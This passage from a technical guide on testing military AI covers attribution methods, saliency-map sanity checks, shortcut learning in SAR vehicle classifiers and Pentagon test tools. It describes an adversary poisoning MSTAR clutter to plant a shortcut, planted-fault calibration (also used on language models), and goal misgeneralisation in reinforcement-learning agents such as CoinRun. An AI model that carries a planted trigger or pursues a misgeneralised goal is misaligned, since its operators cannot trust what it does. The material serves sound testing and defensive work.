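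The three averages add up to 0.9, and clutter accounts for 39% of that total. The ground around a vehicle should carry no information about the vehicle's type, so this is a strong sign of a shortcut. The classifier may still give the right answer with the clutter hidden, since its confidence is then 0.6.

For *n* regions, the general formula for region *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

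where the sum covers every set *S* of the other regions, |*S*| is the number of regions in the set and *v* is the score when only those regions are visible. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in *S* come before *i*.

Three regions need eight runs of the model, one for each combination. The number doubles with every added region, so the 300 squares of the earlier covering test would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ runs. With that many regions, analysts sample random orders instead. A hundred orders of 300 squares take about 30,000 runs, or 17 minutes per image at 30 runs a second. With a few regions that mean something to a person, the calculation is exact and needs very little computing, but someone has to outline them.

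### Choosing a method for a detector

The gradient methods and concept vectors explain one number at a time. For a detector, the analyst has to choose that number, usually the label score of one candidate box, and the result doesn't explain why the box is where it is. She could compute separate maps for the box's coordinates, but would then have to interpret several maps for every object. D-RISE is the natural first choice for a detector because it treats the box and the label together and doesn't need the model's weights. It is the wrong choice for a plain classifier, as XAITK-Saliency's *Tutorial* warns about its own version of the method.

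| Method | Access needed | Work for one image | Use with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Weights | Dozens to hundreds of gradients | One chosen score at a time |
| Grad-CAM | Weights of a convolutional network | One gradient | One chosen score, on a coarse grid |
| Concept activation vectors | Weights and example images of the concept | One gradient, after a few hundred set-up runs | One chosen score at a time |
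| RISE | Confidence scores | 1,000 or more runs | Unsuitable |
| D-RISE | Boxes and confidence scores | 1,000 or more runs | Covers box and label together |
| Shapley values | Confidence scores and region outlines | 8 runs for three regions | Works if D-RISE's similarity serves as the score |

### Background clutter in the MSTAR dataset

The three radar regions come from *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which measured how much classifiers rely on clutter in MSTAR, the standard public set of radar images of military vehicles. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA released MSTAR in the late 1990s. Its ten classes include T-72 tanks, BTR-70 troop carriers, ZIL-131 trucks and a bulldozer. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues,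 2023) lists all ten. In the usual test, a network trains on images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and then classifies vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99% right.

Li and colleagues computed Shapley values for the target, shadow and clutter in eight networks. The outlines of these regions came from an existing set based on 3D models of the vehicles, and they don't always match the radar image. To hide a region, they filled it with faint random noise, because plain black would have looked like a radar shadow. Clutter supplied 27% to 50% of the total, depending on the network, and in four of the eight it contributed more than the target did. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also had the largest clutter share, 49.7%, so a team choosing by test accuracy would have picked the network that relied most on the ground.

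The cause lies partly in how the images were made. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but grass can differ in height, density and moisture. The ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness differed between vehicle classes but was much the same in each class's training and test images. A network could therefore use the ratio to identify the class. To test this explanation, Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter in each image to give it a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, whatever the class. Lowering an image's ratio from 17 to 12 decibels, for instance, means brightening its clutter by a factor of 10^(5/20), or about 1.8. The clutter's contribution dropped, which supports the explanation. But the larger networks still relied on the clutter, probably because rescaling leaves its texture intact.

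In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) recounts much earlier warnings about MSTAR. Ralf Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter common to the training and test images. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. Belloni and colleagues found that a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they hid the clutter, and to 27% when they hid the target instead. Some of that loss may come from the masks, since the classifier had never seen an image with a blank region.

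Shaya avoids this problem by training a separate network on each kind of masked image. With the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image blacked out, which removes the vehicle, a network still named the vehicle type correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This method measures what a network can learn from the clutter, but not how much a network trained on unmasked images uses it, which the Shapley study measures.

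In ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset, the background can still indicate the vehicle type, despite the dataset's 40 types of civilian vehicle and several kinds of terrain. When training and test images came from the same places, Shaya found that a network classified 63.3% of images correctly with the vehicle removed, where guessing would give 2.5%. He then trained networks on sandstone and bare soil and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

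| What the network sees | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing the background raises accuracy in the new scenes by eight points, so the background does harm there. But the network given only the square around the vehicle still loses 64 points when the scene changes, compared with 74 for the network given the whole image, so most of the drop must have another cause. Some of the remaining drop could still come from background, because the square is 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's box is only 45, which leaves about two-thirds of the square as ground. A team that found and fixed this shortcut would still have a detector that failed in new terrain.

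Training on more radar data did not remove the shortcut either. SARATR-X, a general-purpose radar model pretrained on about 180,000 images, scored 79.2% on MSTAR with the vehicle removed from the images, about six points higher than a network pretrained on photographs. The two scored equally on whole images. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint and tests only one radar-pretrained model, but the difference appeared in every repeat on both datasets.

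Some shortcuts don't depend on any one region of the image. Shaya also trained networks on 30 vehicle types seen from both 15 and 60 degrees and ten types seen only from 15. When tested on images of the ten at 60 degrees, the networks got 9.0% right and assigned 89.5% to one of the other 30 types. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when no type had training images at 60 degrees. The networks had apparently learned to treat any image taken from 60 degrees as one of the 30. The viewing angle affects the whole image, so a saliency map would be unlikely to reveal this shortcut, but a table of training images by vehicle and angle would show that the 60-degree images were missing for ten types.

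An adversary could also create a shortcut on purpose. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added noise to the clutter in MSTAR so that it matched the vehicle class. A classifier trained on the altered images scored 99.86% on test images altered the same way and 82.18% on clean ones. Testing only on altered images would have hidden this drop.

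These studies are better evidence than the familiar story of an army neural network that learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones instead of finding tanks. That story is best treated as a legend, because its details vary between tellings and nobody has verified it.

### The Pentagon's shared tools

A test team doesn't have to write all of this software. The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a Pentagon programme that pays for common testing tools. In November 2022, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) asked companies for prototypes, Bennet (2022) reported in *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) explained that many testers lacked knowledge of AI and that few tools covered operationally realistic conditions. The office restricted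 JATIC to testing models rather than whole systems, and started with image classification and object detection.

Five of the tools matter most here:

- MAITE, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, is a set of standard interfaces for datasets, models, metrics and image alterations. A team writes a small wrapper for its own detector once, and any tool that follows the standard can then run it.
- DataEval examines datasets. It looks for duplicates and outliers, for differences between training and operational data, and for correlations that could teach a model a shortcut.
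- NRTK, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, alters images to imitate realistic conditions, including the effects of particular sensors.
- XAITK-Saliency makes saliency maps, including D-RISE maps. The company Kitware develops both this tool and NRTK.
- checkmaite, documented by the software company OpenTeams, brings the others together behind one programming interface and a point-and-click application for testers who don't write code.

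For the invented vehicle detector, the team could begin with DataEval, which should flag that vehicles and roads occur together if the training images are labeled by type of ground. The team would then wrap the detector and the test images for MAITE and measure accuracy on the unaltered images. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Torchvision Object Detection Example* (2024) goes through these steps with a public detector before adding an alteration to the images. Next, the team would use NRTK to alter the images, for example with increasing levels of blur, and note where accuracy drops. It would make D-RISE maps for a few images on either side of the drop and check whether the hot areas lie on the vehicles. If they lie on the roads, the team would run the road-for-grass test, which it can wrap as another MAITE alteration, and plan a field trial to confirm the result.

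NRTK's *Test and Analyze Model Robustness with NRTK and XAITK* demonstrates the middle of this sequence on 27 drone images from a public dataset. The code applies five levels of blur and five levels of white speckle, makes a D-RISE map for up to ten detections in each image, and scores how well the map's hot area matches the true box. The team can track this score as the images get worse, instead of relying on people's readings of the maps, which may differ.

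The example needs a few changes before testers copy it. It uses 150 masks per image, while OpenTeams suggests 1,000. It also skips any image in which the detector finds nothing, so its results leave out the most serious failures. Entering the true boxes for those images would include them. The mask colour is also wrong, because the code multiplies an average brightness of about 95 by 255 and stores the result in eight bits, which turns the intended grey into a lighter one of about 161. The last sample in the OpenTeams tutorial appears to have a typing error in the same setting, with 11 instead of 111 for one of the three colours.

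The tools are more limited than the methods in this section. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite (API) Conventions* describes a detector interface that passes on classes, scores and boxes. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and concept vectors also need activations or gradients, so a team using these methods has to work with the model directly. PyPI's *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)* describes MAITE as meant for supervised models, and OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation* covers only image classification and object detection. Developers can define new MAITE interfaces for text or audio, but the saliency and image-alteration tools would not help with a language model or a flight controller.

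Public documents only partly show where JATIC stood in late 2026. An undated OpenTeams page describes it as funded from fiscal year 2023 to 2029. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes an official promise that existing programmes will continue without interruption. JATIC therefore probably continues, but neither that article nor ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) mentions it, so a team should confirm this before relying on government support in a multi-year test strategy. The risk is limited because a team could keep using and modifying XAITK and NRTK if the funding stopped. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) explains that both are open source.

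## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually computes. Suppose the team runs a saliency tool on the vehicle detector and the map highlights the truck. A tester can't tell by looking whether the map is faithful, because she doesn't know what the model computes. She can only judge whether it is plausible, meaning that it highlights what she would have used herself. For a detector that relies on the road, a faithful map would highlight the road and not the truck. A tool that highlighted the truck would hide the fault the team was looking for.

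A saliency map can look convincing without showing how the model reached its decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from common methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using the model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the filter's output. The filter would draw the same outline of a truck for any model, so an outline in a saliency map isn't enough to show that the model found the truck. Integrated gradients partly shares this problem. It multiplies gradients by the difference between each pixel and a baseline value, so the shapes in the picture can show through even if the gradients are meaningless.

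### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues devised a test for this concern. The tester makes a saliency map from the trained model, replaces the last layer's weights with random numbers and makes the map again. She repeats this layer by layer towards the input until no learned weights remain, comparing each new map with the original. If the map hardly changes, the method isn't describing what the model learned.

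Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as layers were given random weights. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and from its combination with Grad-CAM stayed nearly the same throughout. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a picture of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the signs of the scores, which separate pixels that raise the output from pixels that lower it, lost their correlation with the original almost at once, and a tester judging by eye would have missed this change.

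In a companion test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its maps could still look sensible. Guided backpropagation, for example, highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to models that draw boxes around objects.

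A poor method can pass the weight test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that maps of random noise score well, and that a map can score well for changing even when the new weights barely affect the model's output. A method can also fail because of the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images and passed. A team should therefore run the test on its own images. It has good reason to drop a method that fails there, but should still test further any method that passes.

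### Deleting and inserting pixels

In a more direct check, the tester removes the pixels that the map ranks highest and records the model's confidence as they disappear. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the confidence curve. In the reverse test, called insertion, the tester starts with an empty image, restores the highest-ranked pixels first and looks for a fast rise in confidence.

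Suppose removing the image a quarter at a time, in the map's order of importance, lowers the vehicle score from 0.93 to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The area under this curve is about 0.30. If removing pixels in random order gives 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, the area is about 0.55, so the map appears to have highlighted pixels that affect the model's score.

However, a model may fail on an altered image because of the damage itself, rather than because it lost information it needed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large standard image set. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from about 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the damaged photographs reached about 64%, so most of the useful information was still there, and the first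 network had failed largely because it had never seen images like these.

The replacement colour can therefore determine the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven saliency methods on a breast MRI classifier and removed image patches in four ways. The classifier was a transformer, a network that passes information between patches using computed "attention" weights, so they could also exclude a patch from the computation altogether. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for removing patches in random order and for two of the methods. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

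| How the tester removes a patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with extreme black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Replace with extreme white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Replace with the image's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Make the network ignore it | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Both methods are clearly better than chance when the network ignores the patches, but neither is when the patches are black. Poolpol and colleagues also found that most methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases even though their deletion scores differed substantially, so a sensible-looking map was poor evidence of faithfulness. The classifier was right in only 57% of test cases, and the ranking of methods may be different for a stronger model.

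A convolutional detector has no attention weights to switch off, so a team needs another way to remove parts of an image cleanly. FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds, lets researchers remove a beak, wing or tail while keeping the rest of the picture normal. To avoid the damage that pixel removal causes, *ConEx* (2026) uses FunnyBirds alongside ordinary deletion scores to test a new saliency method. A test team with a good simulator could do the same by rendering a scene with and without its road, although simulated images may differ from real camera images.

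The choice of fill matters particularly for D-RISE. A deletion test that uses the same grey fill as D-RISE's masks comes close to checking the method against itself, so a different fill makes a better check.

### Retraining without the pixels

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour and trains new networks on the altered images. Because the new networks are trained on images with these replacements, a loss of accuracy should come from the lost information rather than the unfamiliar look of the images. The researchers removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting.

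Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal, and often worse. An edge filter matched or beat them. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random removal.

Retraining creates another problem because, as with the drop-column technique, the new network may learn to use other cues in place of the missing ones. If it learns from the vehicles once the roads are removed, its accuracy stays high, even if the fielded detector relied entirely on roads and the map correctly showed this.

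The shape or position of the gap can also reveal the answer. Suppose the label depends on whether an object is on the left or right of the picture. If the tester uses a good map to cut out the object, the retrained network learns the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. A network that saw only the shapes of the gaps reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for whole images.

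This leak probably explains much of the confusion in earlier rankings. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first, and the two rankings had a correlation of about zero. They then tried a less visible filling, which replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones) plus a little noise. The correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining made little difference to the ranking with this filling, so they stopped retraining. Their version, called ROAD, took 33 seconds for one method on their computer, while ROAR took 65 minutes.

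ROAD takes little enough computation for a test team to use, but its scores should be interpreted carefully. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that processing a map without using the model or the data often improves its ROAR score. ROAR favours blurry maps, and ROAD shows the same pattern. A coarse method such as Grad-CAM may therefore outscore a fine-grained one simply because its maps are blurrier. A team can check for this by blurring all the maps equally and scoring them again.

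### When two methods disagree

Teams often run several methods and hope they agree. The earlier model whose score is capped at 1, *F* = min(1, 1.5*v* + 0.5*r*), shows why correct methods may disagree. The table gives the methods' results for this model when the vehicle and road are both fully visible.

| Method | Vehicle | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Covering one at a time (drop in score) | 0.5 | 0 |
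| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Every row is correct by its own definition. Covering the road has no effect because the vehicle alone is enough to bring the score to 1. The last two methods divide the whole score between the features. The army wants to know how the model scores a vehicle without a road and a road without a vehicle. The covering test tries both cases directly, and the scores are 1 and 0.5 respectively.

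In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace disagreement between attribution methods to assumptions such as the choice of reference image and how the software alters the input. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that the scores researchers use to compare saliency maps don't adequately reflect what the user wants to know.

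Agreement between attribution methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide up the same total, so they can agree for a reason unrelated to the army's question. Disagreement is often more useful, because it points to a cue whose effect the team can test by editing images.

### Planted shortcuts that people missed

All these checks compare maps with the model's behaviour, but a test team also needs to know whether a person using a saliency tool would notice a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by deliberately training shortcuts into models. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

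They then confirmed that each model had learned the shortcut. They added the tag to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the tag's class. They treated a model as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut and class.

When the tester knew about the tag and looked at tagged images, the maps highlighted it. On a similarity scale where unrelated pictures score near zero and identical ones score 1, the hand X-ray maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map showing only the tag. But maps from sound models, which didn't rely on the tag, also highlighted it, with scores of 0.41 to 0.81 across the three tasks. The attribution methods missed the blurred background even when the tester knew about it. Concept activation vectors found the tag and the stripes when the tester named them, and they raised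 fewer false alarms, but they also missed the blur.

The researchers compared maps from faulty and sound models on images without the tag, to imitate a tester who doesn't know about the shortcut. They concluded that the maps would not alert her, but the evidence is weaker than their wording suggests. The similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, so the maps did differ. Still, a tester with one model has no sound copy to compare it with, and a strange map of an untagged image wouldn't lead her to the tag.

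The stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated dog classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and training-image ranking lists the training pictures that most influenced an output.

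| What people saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat less willing to deploy a faulty model, but the only group to reject it was the one that saw concept scores and received a warning.

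The vehicle detector is easier to check in one respect because the test images from the exercise area contain roads, so a map could show the shortcut if the tester looked. Her main problem would be false alarms, since a map can highlight the road even when the detector doesn't rely on it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score any type of explanation on this task. The two findings are compatible if maps contain traces of a shortcut that a person can't see but a statistical comparison can detect.

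People may notice more if a computer sorts a model's many explanations before they look at them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an older method, SpRAy, that groups similar heatmaps to reveal a model's different strategies. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, applied a similar idea to sound. Their software lists the sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations, and a person reviews the list. In controlled tests it reliably exposed learned shortcuts, including one classifier's use of laughter to recognise applause. Haze or a slight blur in a set of image patches would be harder for a reviewer to recognise than laughter in a recording.

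### The impossibility theorem

Better software can't remove every limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can do no better than guessing at some questions that testers ask. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Its members have two properties:

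- They are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baseline.
- They are linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature changes within a set range around its current value, or, for example, whether it responds at all. The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously over that range, and the baseline lies at least partly outside it. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

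Under these conditions, any rule that uses only the attribution to choose between two possible behaviours satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is how often the rule flags a model that has the behaviour, and specificity is how often it clears a model that doesn't, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. A coin flip scores 50% on both. A rule with 90% sensitivity can have at most 10% specificity, which a tester could match by ignoring the model and flagging at random nine times in ten.

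For example, suppose the only feature is the brightness of a road patch, which is 0.5 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Attribution | Effect of a small change near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: climbs to 0.6 by brightness 0.3, then stays level | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | None |
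| B: climbs steadily by 0.12 for each 0.1 of brightness | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Output changes |
| C: level throughout | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | None |

Models A and B have the same attribution but behave differently near the image, while models A and C behave the same there but have different attributions. So the tester can't infer the behaviour from the attribution.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks may not cause this trouble in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tables of numbers, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests covered single pixels, while a military team usually asks about a whole road or shadow. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments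 don't show how badly the methods do with large, meaningful regions.

Attributions are still useful in several cases. They describe a linear model correctly, and a plain gradient correctly shows the effect of a sufficiently small change in the input. A team can also use any attribution map to choose what to test next, since a wrong guess would only waste time.

The most useful survivor is to ask the model directly, many times. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* units for each unit of change in the feature, and the tester wants to detect any effect of at least *ε* within a distance *δ*. With *n* random trials, she never flags an insensitive model, and she catches a sensitive one with probability

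1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ.

If *L* is 1, *ε* is 0.01 and *δ* is 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance. If *L* is 10, she needs 57 trials for a 90% chance. A team rarely knows *L* for a neural network, and *L* is large if the model's output jumps sharply. The number of trials also grows rapidly with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels with *L* = 1, Bilodeau and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 trials to exceed 90%, which would take about 11 minutes at 30 images a second.

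The road-for-grass test is a direct trial of this kind, and it avoids the growth in numbers by changing the whole road at once.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, finds that when cues occur together, as roads and vehicles do, equally good models can rely on different cues. No ranking of the cues can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A team that ranks cues for one trained detector shouldn't expect the ranking to hold after retraining.

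### Calibrating a tool with planted faults

A team can test an explanation tool on models with planted faults, which are known defects trained into a model on purpose. Researchers also plant faults in language models. The team trains 20 detectors with planted shortcuts and 20 without, and confirms which are which by adding the cue to images and counting how many answers change. An analyst who doesn't know which models are faulty, or what the faults are, then examines all 40 with the tool and flags or clears each one under a rule fixed in advance, so the result measures the tool and the analyst together.

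Suppose she flags 18 of the 20 faulty models and 3 of the 20 sound ones. If *p* is the share of real models with a fault, *s* the share of faulty models she flags and *f* the share of sound models she flags, then the chance that a flagged model is faulty is

*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

If *p* is 10%, 100 of every 1,000 models are faulty and 900 are sound. She flags 90 of the faulty models and 135 of the sound ones. That makes 225 flags, of which 90 are correct, so a flag raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 40%. She clears the other 775, of which 10 are faulty, so a clear result lowers the chance to about 1.3%. A flag is therefore a reason to run another test, though most flagged models would turn out to be sound.

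Twenty models of each kind are too few to estimate these figures precisely. The exact 95% interval, calculated from the probability of each possible count, runs from 68% to 99% for the faulty models and from 3% to 38% for the sound ones.

| | Measured rates | Worst ends of both intervals | Best ends of both intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 90% | 68% | 99% |
| Sound models flagged | 15% | 38% | 3% |
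| Chance of a fault after a flag | 40% | 17% | 77% |
| Chance of a fault after a clear result | 1.3% | 5.4% | 0.1% |

The two rates are unlikely to both be at the worst ends of their intervals, so the outer columns overstate the uncertainty somewhat. But the intervals assume that the 40 models are independent. If the team trained them all on nearly the same images, the models may resemble one another, and the true uncertainty is larger. With 100 models of each kind and the same rates, the chance of a fault after a flag would be between 28% and 55%, calculated the same way.

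The starting figure of 10% is also a guess. If 30% of models were faulty, a flag would raise the chance that a model is faulty to 72%, and a clear result would lower it to 4.8%.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. A pasted tag is visible and stays in one place. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) found that networks learn shortcuts in an image's frequencies (its mix of coarse and fine patterns), which people can't easily see. Planted faults also tend to be extreme. In the 2022 experiments, the models scored either above 85% or below 10% on the shortcut test, while a real detector may rely partly on the road and partly on the vehicle.

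If the analyst caught only half of real faults, with the false-alarm rate unchanged, a flag would mean a 27% chance of a fault. After a clear result, the chance would be 6.1%, nearly five times the calculated figure. If she flagged faulty and sound models equally often, neither result would change the team's estimate of the chance of a fault.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers varied the strength of a planted fault. They put a coloured square on some of the training pictures of dogs, at 17 levels from none of the pictures to all of them, and trained a small network at each level. They then put the square on pictures of ships to test how much each network relied on it. A test team could do the same with roads to find the weakest dependence that its analyst notices. It should also plant some faults that are hard to see, such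 as a slight blur or a change in the camera's noise.

### Accepting a tool

The following procedure is short enough to run before a test. The team records the result for each type of model and image, because a tool that works on daylight photographs may fail on radar images.

1. Write down the question, the tool's settings (including the baseline or mask colour) and the rule for raising a flag.
2. If the weights are available, randomise them layer by layer and compare the maps numerically. Drop the tool if the maps barely change.
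3. Delete pixels in the order of the map, in random order and in the order of an edge filter, using at least two kinds of filling. Drop the tool if it doesn't beat both alternatives with each filling.
4. Give an analyst a blind mixture of sound models and models with planted faults, including weak and hard-to-see ones. Report both error rates with their intervals, and reject the tool if the unfavourable ends would make its flags useless for the decision at hand.
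5. Accept the tool only for choosing what to test next. Before reporting that a detector relies on a cue, change the cue in the images and count the answers that change.

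## Examining learned control policies in drones and aircraft

The vehicle detector gives one answer for each picture, but software that flies a drone chooses an action many times a second, and each action changes what the sensors record next. Developers often train such software by reinforcement learning. A program, the agent, tries actions in a simulator and receives a number, the reward, after each one. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to increase the reward. The agent's resulting rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The American manual on operational tests of AI excludes reinforcement learning, so a team testing a policy must choose its own methods. Most published experiments with those methods used agents that play games.

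### Why a policy is harder to examine than a classifier

Training aims for the largest possible total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *rₜ* is the reward after decision *t* and the discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1.

Suppose an army buys a small drone that lands itself on a marked pad. In the simulator, its control policy earned 100 points for landing on the pad, lost 50 for a crash and lost 1 for each second in the air. At 20 decisions a second, a one-minute approach takes 1,200 decisions. If each decision had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the landing, about 30% of approaches would succeed. The decision that causes a crash may come long before it, so an explanation of the last camera frame could miss that decision.

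The reward may not match the mission either. If a headwind leaves the drone needing another 160 seconds to land, landing scores 100 − 160 = −60 points, while crashing at once scores −50. The discount factor *γ* also affects how much a future landing counts. A landing one minute away is worth less than a thousandth of a point when *γ* is 0.99, and about 30 points when *γ* is 0.999.

A tester also has no list of correct actions to check a control policy against. For an image classifier, she can label each picture "vehicle" or "no vehicle", but a drone can safely pass a tree on either side, so she has to judge whole flights.

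### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A well-chosen reward does not remove the risk. Suppose the landing pad is beside a tall mast in every simulated scene. A policy that flies to the mast then earns as much reward in training as one that flies to the pad. On a real field where the two are 200 metres apart, the policy that learned to fly to the mast would still avoid trees, correct for the wind and land smoothly, but near the mast instead of the pad. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It resembles the road-based detector's shortcut, except that the drone acts on it for the whole flight. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the network stores an aim.

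Testers need to distinguish it from two other faults, because the remedies differ.

| Fault | Does the drone still fly competently? | Reward earned in the new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lost capability | No | Low |
| Badly chosen reward | Yes | High |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes | Low |

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the fault in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In another game, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests and was trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening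 the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

A success rate can hide this fault. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The landing team should likewise work out how often a drone that ignored the pad would land on it by accident.

More varied training helps, though how much variation is needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the fault. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them everywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the target over a much larger area before the agent stopped using location as a cue.

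### Recording the policy in simulation

To find out what the landing policy is flying towards, the tester can run it in a simulator and record the observation, activations, action and reward at every decision. She should also save the simulator's complete state so she can return to any moment, change one thing and rerun the flight from there. If she moves the mast ten seconds into the approach and the drone turns to follow it, she has good evidence that the policy learned the wrong goal.

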